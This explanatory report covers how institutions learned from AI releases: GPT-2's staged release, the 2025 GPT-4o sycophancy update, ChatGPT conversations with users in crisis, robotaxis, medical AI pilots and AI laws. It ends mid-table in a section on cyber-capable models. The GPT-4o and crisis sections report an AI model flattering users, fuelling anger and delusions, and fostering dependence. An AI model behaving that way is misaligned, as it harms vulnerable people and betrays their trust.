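When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse. It had built the model in four sizes. It released the version with 124 million parameters (the values a model learns in training) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and four outside research groups did during those months.

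Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with OpenAI through Cornell University, showed people machine-written news stories about North Korea, with 200 readers for each of the three larger models. Readers rated how clear, accurate and believable a story was, which gave a credibility score from 1 to 10. The scores averaged 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from the smallest of the three models to the largest. The gap between the two largest was not statistically significant, so moving to the largest model seemed to add little risk of more convincing fake news. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

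Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained copies of GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist movements. The copies soon produced text that fitted each ideology, and an existing detector was much worse at recognising this text as machine-written than text from the original GPT-2.

OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* estimated that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% or more. Suppose a school system checks 10,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds catches 95 of the 100, but it also flags 495 human-written essays, so more than four in five accusations are false. Three years before ChatGPT, Solaiman and colleagues suggested that schools might need to track other signs, such as how long a text took to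 write.

Most of these findings did not depend on public release. Kreps and McCain tested the largest model before the public could use it, and giving researchers access during a long delay could have produced the same results. Public release mainly showed that people found good uses for the smaller models, such as completing computer code, and that little misuse followed. OpenAI monitored public forums and saw some talk of misuse but no serious attempts. It admitted that this monitoring would not reveal what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

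OpenAI also had less control over the steps than its timetable suggests. By August 2019 it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and one group of students published a similar model. Stability AI lost control of a staged release in 2022. It first offered its image generator only through its own servers, but the model's files leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same paper estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

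OpenAI alone decided how to respond to its partners' findings. In the August post releasing the next size of the model, the company wrote that research on convincing fake text had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It said that misuse or a partner's findings could change its plans for the full model, but did not specify which findings would. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly because auditors might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

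### The argument over what GPT-2 showed

In its March 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI presented the release of GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected publicly. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that Brundage thought the release had foreshadowed iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step, and that none of the caution had assumed a sudden jump. Brundage feared that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that it would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

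The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage, because the worries they raise about fake news, impersonation and spam are ordinary ones that make sense however AGI arrives. OpenAI is right that the misuse it feared did not appear that year, but nobody knows what would have happened if it had released the largest model in February. GPT-2 also tended to lapse into gibberish after a few paragraphs, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about how much caution a stronger model needs.

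Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often, with minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI could always do this, because some new systems might differ greatly from earlier ones. When changes are small, a lesson from one model is more likely to apply to the next, but small changes are also harder to learn from. Trager's approach also assumes that the developer can tell which changes are minor.

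### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI misjudged one such change in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company expected the difference to be fairly subtle, but the model became sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

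OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

The company had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

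- Automated tests of knowledge and behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to a model that was too nice to ordinary ones.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off.
- In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, the people who tried the update seemed to like it.

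OpenAI followed the A/B test and later called this the wrong decision. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled it because users kept coming back.

An A/B test has a proper comparison group, which most AI releases lack. But this test compared how much people liked the two versions, and people can like a model that is bad for them. Testing ten times as many users would probably have produced the same misleading result, with greater statistical confidence.

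Wider use exposed the problem quickly. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, watched user feedback and its own data over the weekend, and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, and to announce even small updates.

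All five links of the learning loop worked within about a week, faster than in any of the public programmes covered earlier. OpenAI could see the effect, had the authority to act and still had the old version. It was also free to ignore its own testers, and nobody outside could check whether the remaining tests were adequate. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that ten days before the update, OpenAI had removed "mass manipulation" from the risks that its framework covered before deployment. That decision may have been unrelated to the update, but it did not need a regulator's approval.

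### Harms that build up slowly

Withdrawing the update solved the problem only if the previous version was safe, and there were already signs that it was not. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March 2025, weeks before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a rush of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The same month, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that her son had suffered a "delusional breakdown" involving the chatbot. OpenAI caught a sudden change between versions, but comparing versions could not reveal a harm present in both.

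According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a more humanlike voice feature introduced in May 2024 prompted OpenAI's first study of how its chatbot affected people. A four-week trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in March 2025, followed 981 people and found that those who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned people to different voices and topics, but not to different amounts of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round.

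Even so, the study gave OpenAI a reason to test new models for emotional reliance. In May 2025 the company acknowledged that its research on the subject was not yet part of its process for releasing models. A company can therefore fail at the third link of the loop even when the researchers and the decision-makers both work there.

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. The same day, the company published *Helping people when they need it most*, which conceded that its systems had sometimes failed in sensitive situations and that its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations. A week later, OpenAI said it was starting to send some conversations with people in acute distress to models that reason before they answer, and it outlined plans for the next 120 days. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)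 reports that OpenAI said this work was already under way, so the lawsuit may have affected the timing of the changes more than their content.

On 27 October 2025, seven months after the emails, OpenAI first published estimates of how many users were affected. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives them as shares of ChatGPT's weekly users. The last column multiplies these shares by the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in April.

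| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week, out of 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 |

These counts include many people who would have been in crisis anyway, and some whom the chatbot may have helped, so they don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI also warned that its estimates could change materially.

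The same announcement shows how much a developer can miss without the right test. OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default model in August, partly on the grounds that it handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o. By October it had a new test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. The August version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27% of them, and an updated version did so in 92%. On a similar test of emotional reliance, the figure rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI had chosen conversations in which models were likely to fail, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use. But hundreds of millions of people had been using the August version before OpenAI published any such result.

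OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, about 17 months after the voice feature that prompted the first study. This was a real change, but the company still defines the harms, grades most of the answers and chooses what to publish. Clinicians who reviewed answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and the company warned that future measurements might not be comparable with its current ones. Without a fixed baseline, outsiders won't be able to tell whether ChatGPT is becoming safer or the definitions are changing.

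Lawsuits have given outsiders another source of evidence. In their August 2025 complaint, the parents quoted their son's conversations at length and alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Without the lawsuit, the public might never have learned that such flags existed. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death, and the courts have not decided the case. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages they had to check.

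State governments followed much later. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, encouraging dependence and rushing from one release to the next without enough testing. Some of these allegations rely on warnings from former OpenAI employees. If the states win, courts could force OpenAI to make changes, but their rulings would partly concern models that most people no longer use.

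### Driverless cars in California

California regulates driverless cars in stages. A company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test cars with a safety driver, another to test them without one, and a third to offer them to the public. The Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Companies must report collisions within ten days. While testing, they must report each year how often a car's automated system was switched off because it failed or a driver had to take over.

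This gives the state more information than it has about chatbots, but the reporting requirements left out some important problems. By August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars obstructed its crews. Most were not collisions, so the companies did not have to include them in their collision reports. The commission nevertheless voted 3–1 that month to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated.

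On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video Cruise showed it the next day ended before the dragging, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. The department received a full copy on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

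The regulator took 22 days to stop the service, and would probably have acted sooner if it had known about the dragging from the start. Staged permits gave California the authority to act, but much of its evidence came from the company under investigation. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

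California was able to respond more selectively to Waymo, reversing one step of its rollout without ending the whole service. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they gave more than half a million rides a week.

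Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer on average, though the analysis is Waymo's own. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because American roads average only about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or roughly three over that distance.

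The freeway ban doesn't contradict the safety figures. An average over millions of ordinary trips can miss a fault that appears only at roadworks, and a car that drives into a closure may kill somebody the next time. California acted on a near miss, much as aviation regulators do, instead of waiting for a serious crash. But if the ban lasts long enough for people to go back to driving themselves, it could cause more injuries than it prevents. The state should therefore specify what Waymo must show before its cars can return to freeways.

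### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah began a pilot on 5 October 2026 with a preset schedule for loosening supervision. Nolla Health's AI system can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

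This design limits the damage from an early mistake and ensures that somebody looks for errors. How much the state can learn depends on how common the errors are. If the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 20, physicians are almost certain to see one among the first 100. If it does so with one in 1,000, they have about a 10% chance of seeing one by the 100th patient and a 39% chance by the 500th. No serious mistakes in 500 patients would suggest that the true rate is below about 0.6%.

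That may be good enough for acne creams, but it would not be for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000. Utah would need longer stages before it let an AI make more dangerous choices. Reviewers may also become less alert after seeing hundreds of correct prescriptions, so the state could include some with known errors to check on them.

The pilot is too new to judge by its results. Its stages are based on the number of patients, which is a sensible way to decide when to review the evidence. But a company can reach its 500th patient even if the system works poorly, so officials also need to decide how many errors would send the pilot back a stage.

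### A randomised trial of breast screening

Sweden's rollout of AI in mammography screening provides the strongest evidence in this section because researchers assigned women to the new system at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of the trial, which included about 106,000 women. In the ordinary group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas, and usually only one radiologist read the scans rated as lower risk.

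Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that radiologists had to do 44% fewer readings with AI.

Finding more cancers does not always help patients, since some grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which are often more aggressive. With AI, there were 1.55 per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the 1.76 without it. The trial shows that AI support was about as safe as the usual method on this measure, but not that it was safer, because the difference was not statistically significant.

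A screening service can run a trial like this fairly easily because it already invites women in large numbers, reads their scans in a standard way and records who later develops cancer. The trial still took nearly five years, from the first patient in April 2021 to the full results in January 2026. Part of that delay was unavoidable because the researchers had to wait two years after each screening to see which cancers it had missed. The trial tested one AI system, and a hospital that buys a very different one can't assume it works as well.

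### Why the comparison is unfair to chatbots

The table follows each rollout through the learning loop.

| Rollout | Effect | Who measured it | Who could act | What changed | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Little visible misuse | OpenAI and its partners | OpenAI | OpenAI released the larger sizes | No clear harm to prevent |
| GPT-4o update | Flattery | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI restored the old version | Mostly, within days |
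| ChatGPT users in crisis | Delusions, dependence and possible links to suicide | OpenAI, with clinicians | OpenAI, later courts | New training and tests | Too late for some users |
| Cruise | Injured pedestrian | Cruise and government agencies | California | Suspended permits | After 22 days |
| Waymo on freeways | Near misses | Waymo and the authorities | California | Freeway ban | Before any reported injury |
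| Utah prescriptions | Not yet known | Physicians | Utah | Nothing yet | Too early to say |
| Swedish screening | More cancers found | Trial researchers | Health services | Evidence ready for their decisions | After nearly five years |

The rollouts that regulators or researchers controlled have better evidence and clearer ways to scale back, partly because the systems were much narrower. A self-driving car has one main job, and officials can count its crashes and miles. Researchers can likewise count the cancers a screening system finds or misses. ChatGPT gives tax advice, writes essays and comforts lonely people, and a good result means something different in each case. Even an excellent regulator would have found ChatGPT harder to measure, while a company running its own mammography trial might have done quite well. Utah also chose a mild condition and a short list of treatments, so a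 good result there would partly reflect an easy task.

Comparing systems with similar jobs gives a better idea of how much control matters. Tesla did not need California's driverless permits to sell Autopilot, which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. The federal road safety agency opened an investigation in August 2021, after identifying 11 crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas using such features had hit vehicles or other objects at emergency scenes. In December 2023, almost six years after the first of those crashes, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add safeguards, whereas California took three weeks to suspend Cruise. Blame was harder to assign in Tesla's case, because a human was supposed to be watching the road, but the state's power to suspend Cruise's permit probably made a difference too.

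Regulators could borrow some of these methods for particular uses of a general model. A health ministry could test a chatbot's advice to people in crisis on the same set of cases every year and have clinicians who don't work for the developer grade the answers. It could also require the developer to report serious incidents within ten days, as California does for collisions. These measures would work only for harms that somebody had already defined. OpenAI, for example, had no launch test for sycophancy until after users had encountered it.

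## How quickly public institutions have responded to AI

By December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's launch, the European Union and three US states had passed laws on the most capable AI models. These laws show that legislatures can respond to AI, but a law is evidence that they learn from releases only if it addresses something a release revealed, rather than something forecast.

### Six sets of rules

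The table measures each delay from the release that most plausibly prompted the rules or, if there was none, from an earlier bill or proposal.

| Rules | Starting point | Law made | In force | Delay until in force | Did releases shape the content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | ChatGPT, November 2022 | July 2024 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | 32 months, then 44 | Partly |
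| EU rules for high-risk uses | Proposal, April 2021 | July 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028, after postponement | 79 and 87 months | Mostly not |
| EU ban on "nudifier" AI | Grok images, early 2026 | July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | About 11 months | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Veto of an earlier bill, September 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 15 months | Mostly not |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | Mostly not |
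| Illinois's SB 315 | No clear trigger | July 2026 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | About 5 months after signing | Mostly not |

The length of the delay depends heavily on the starting point. It would be 37 months for California and 49 for New York and Illinois if counted from the release of ChatGPT. The EU ban took more than seven years if counted from DeepNude, a 2019 app that made fake nude pictures of women.

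California's law is already in force. New York has opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### What ChatGPT changed in the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal set rules according to how an AI system is used, so a system for screening job applicants would face strict rules that a spam filter would not. This approach fit poorly with general-purpose models, which have thousands of uses, and the proposal had no rules for them.

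Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators and that the European Parliament's draft of June 2023 was the first to take full account of general-purpose AI. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, objects that the Future of Life Institute, where he works, and others had pointed out the gap in August 2021. Slovenia, then chairing talks among the member states, raised the idea of treating general-purpose AI separately that November. By late 2022 the member states had agreed on some duties for general-purpose systems.

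Uuk helped shape these provisions, so he has a stake in this account, but the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) also dates the first calls for regulation to August 2021. Experts had already found the problem, so the two accounts are compatible if ChatGPT's release mainly made legislators treat it as urgent. The release would then have helped with the third link in the learning loop, getting the attention of a body with authority.

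The final duties reflect both experience and forecasts. Every provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Model releases probably influenced the copyright duties, because writers and artists could see what the models produced. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for systemic risks that were mostly forecasts in 2023, such as help with large cyberattacks or biological weapons.

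The EU was also lucky with its timing. As the Berkman Klein Center's *EU AI Act* (2023) points out, ChatGPT came out while Parliament was still considering the bill, so legislators could fill the gap without starting a new law.

### Powers and standards

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

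Once the Commission had its powers, it used them quickly. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release.

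These requests came weeks after several large AI labs had cybersecurity incidents. This short gap suggests that most of the 44 months went into creating the authority to act. To respond quickly to a release, an institution needs to have its powers beforehand. The timing doesn't prove that the incidents prompted the requests, however, and asking for information doesn't correct anything.

Uuk puts the EU AI Office's staff at more than 125 people, including lawyers and technology specialists. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

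The rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring and education, have taken much longer. Companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following technical standards. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline that August, so in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months and those for AI built into regulated products by 12 months. The bodies published the first standard in October 2026.

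The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that missing standards and slow national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. In this case, the EU learned from experience about its own administration rather than about the effects of AI. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act overregulates and criticizes the EU for giving itself more time without fixing the problem. People who wanted the protections object instead that employers can keep using AI to screen applicants without meeting these rules until December 2027.

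### A ban that followed a scandal

The same amending law bans AI nudifier apps, the clearest example of a legislature learning from deployment. In early 2026, people used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) connects the ban to the global outrage that followed. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that regulators in the EU, Britain and Ireland also opened formal investigations into such images.

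The ban covers AI systems whose purpose is to make such images, and systems that foreseeably make them and lack adequate safeguards. The law gives the "deployment and widespread use" of these systems as a reason for the change.

This harm was unusually easy to act on. Anyone could see the images and tell which company's product had made them, and hardly any politician wanted to defend them. The EU also already had a suitable bill. The Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, mainly to simplify it, and legislators added the ban during negotiations. As with ChatGPT, the EU responded to Grok by changing a bill that was already under discussion. When no suitable bill is pending, a new law might take much longer.

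### State laws written mostly from forecasts

California enacted SB 53 a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill on the most powerful AI models, in September 2024. His veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, called for rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Newsom appointed a group of experts, who drew on research, historical case studies and modelling, and SB 53 put their recommendations into law.

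*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. No AI release had caused a disaster of that kind, so the legislature was relying on forecasts. The main developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but the legislature found that their reporting was not consistent enough, so SB 53 required large developers to publish these frameworks. Legislators had learned much more about companies' disclosures than about how AI was affecting Californians.

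New York and Illinois have AI laws similar to California's SB 53, with some stricter requirements. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. California's legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53. States can evidently pass stricter laws than other states have, but they could do this by reading one another's bills, without waiting for a new AI model to be released.

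Institutions may learn more from SB 53 in future. From January 2027, one state office must send the legislature a yearly summary of safety incidents, and another must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. But the summary will omit most near misses, which give aviation regulators much of their warning. Under the law, the theft of a model's files or the loss of control over a model is a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developers in especially dangerous ways.

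Unlike the duck-hunting rules, the law also requires no automatic response to what the state finds. An earlier version let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators replaced this power with recommendations to the legislature.

### How far the models moved in the meantime

Between the launch of ChatGPT and the start of the EU's duties in August 2025, OpenAI released seven main models: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3. It released at least three more, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, before the Commission could enforce those duties. Six of the ten came out between the veto in California and the day SB 53 took effect. These counts exclude smaller versions and all rival companies' models, but they include some fairly modest upgrades.

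The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, can be used to estimate how much AI models improved during these delays. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2026 Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would rise by about 18 points in the 15 months that SB 53 took and 26 points in the 22 months that the RAISE Act took. Each increase is roughly the size of the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Progress has since been faster than this trend, and *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 reports a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

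These figures don't mean the laws are obsolete. The index measures performance on tests, not harm, and a well-written duty can apply to models that nobody had imagined when the law passed. SB 53 covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including models developed after it passed. The EU put many details into a code of practice, which officials can revise without amending the law.

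But general laws keep up with AI partly because they leave the difficult decisions to developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that the bill sets no specific standards for what companies disclose. When a model gains a dangerous new ability, its developer has to explain how it handles the risk, but the state doesn't have to decide whether the developer's approach is good enough.

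### Schools

School systems can react faster than legislatures. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023, about five weeks after its launch, and dropped the ban that May. This was quick trial and error, but neither decision included guidance for teachers on how to set or mark essays.

RAND, a research organisation that regularly surveys US schools, reported in *More Districts Are Training Teachers on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that 23% of school districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2023 and 48% by autumn 2024. In 2024, the figure was 67% in low-poverty districts and 39% in high-poverty ones.

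AI use in schools has grown faster than guidance on it. In RAND's *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind* (2025), 54% of students and 53% of English, maths and science teachers said they used AI for school. Only 45% of principals reported a school or district policy or guidance on AI, and 34% of teachers reported one on AI and academic integrity. More than 80% of students said teachers had not explicitly taught them how to use AI for schoolwork.

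These surveys count activities, not results. A district that held one afternoon workshop could say it had trained its teachers, and a school could adopt a policy that nobody follows. Even if every district reported training and a policy, researchers would not know whether pupils were learning more or less than before. The uneven response would let researchers compare districts that acted at different times if they had a baseline from before each district changed its rules, but few schools are likely to have one.

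### Three studies of young workers

Governments have much better records of employment, but they still struggle to tell what AI has done to it. Three studies published in 2026 seem to disagree:

- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
- The Banque de France, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.
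- Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

The disagreement comes partly from measuring different things. Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers, and 100 leave and 100 join every year. If it cuts hiring by 20%, young applicants will notice, but the firm will still have 980 workers after a year. That 2% drop is hard to distinguish from normal variation. The French results on hiring and headcount are therefore compatible, and hiring is probably the better early warning.

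Attributing the decline in youth hiring to AI is harder, because ChatGPT came out while central banks were raising interest rates, which discourages hiring. If youth hiring fell by 20% in exposed jobs and 15% in other jobs, a researcher might attribute 5 percentage points to AI. That is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. If higher interest rates hit builders harder than programmers, the true effect of AI would be larger, and if technology firms were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic, it would be smaller. The Canadian finding shows that something besides AI was reducing youth hiring there, but doesn't rule out that AI contributed.

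The three studies give a labour minister good reason to watch young workers closely, but not to conclude that AI explains most of their difficulties. Four years after ChatGPT's launch, the loop has still not moved past its second link. A government can help any young person who can't find work without knowing the cause, but whether it should slow AI adoption or retrain people for different occupations depends on the cause.

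### Approvals, staff and old computers

Public bodies are also slow to use AI themselves, even when it works. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes a tool in a large national school system that uses AI to estimate children's body measurements from ordinary photographs, to help find those who should see a specialist. The team collected data and built an early model within two months. Adding more schools then took over six months, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at each site and fit its visits into the school calendar. By 2026, about a dozen schools had used the tool.

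The other tool analyzes children's reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Before they would allow wider use, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, a way to refer children for help, consent rules, and a plan for continuing the work if leadership changed.

These are only two cases, and people involved in such work chose them to illustrate their own framework. Much of the delay was worthwhile, since a risk score is no use to a child if the school has nobody available to help, and it could harm the child if classmates found out. But the cases show that a better model would not have solved the problem.

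Britain's central government has more money but similar difficulties. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that an estimated 28% of central government computer systems were outdated in 2024. About half of the posts in the government's recruitment campaigns for digital and data staff went unfilled that year.

### Does slow diffusion give institutions time?

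In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies then have to build useful products, and organisations have to change how they work before the products make much difference. This takes especially long in dangerous or heavily regulated fields. If they are right, a model's effects come gradually after its release, and institutions have more time to respond than one would expect from the number of new models.

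They knew of a survey in which 40% of US adults said they used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it only occasionally, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The French finding that total headcount had not visibly fallen also fits their argument.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that AI may be very different from earlier technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan conceded some of this when they restated the argument in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its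 performance on open-ended tasks.

Their argument works best for effects that depend on organisations. A hospital can't replace its radiologists quickly, and the school system in Legara and colleagues' study could not photograph its pupils without approval. But individuals can start using AI without anyone's approval. A pupil can hand in a machine-written essay the same evening, and a lonely person can come to depend on a chatbot within weeks. According to Gstrein and colleagues, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch.

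Hours of AI use are also a poor guide to these harms. Making a fake nude picture of a classmate takes a few minutes and would hardly show up in a survey of working time. Similarly, one capable cyberattacker can do damage before thousands of organisations have improved their defences.

When one person can cause harm with a phone, slow organisations make the problem worse. A school that takes two years to adopt an AI tutor may also take two years to change its exams, even though its pupils started using AI in the first month. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that the economy as a whole will change more slowly than the models. A government could reasonably use that time to prepare for large changes in employment, but it should not expect to have as long to prepare for harms that individuals can cause on their own.

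Institutions may not use the time they have well, which is presumably why Kapoor and colleagues call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, Europe's standards bodies have had more than three years to write the standards for high-risk AI, and they had published one by October 2026.

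## Cyber-capable models in 2026 and the choice to withhold them

In 2026 AI models became much better within months at breaking into computer systems, and Anthropic kept its strongest model from the public so that selected defenders could use it first. The year is therefore a hard test of how quickly institutions can adapt, and of whether it helps to let some of them prepare before a general release.

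| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic starts using a first version of Claude Mythos internally |
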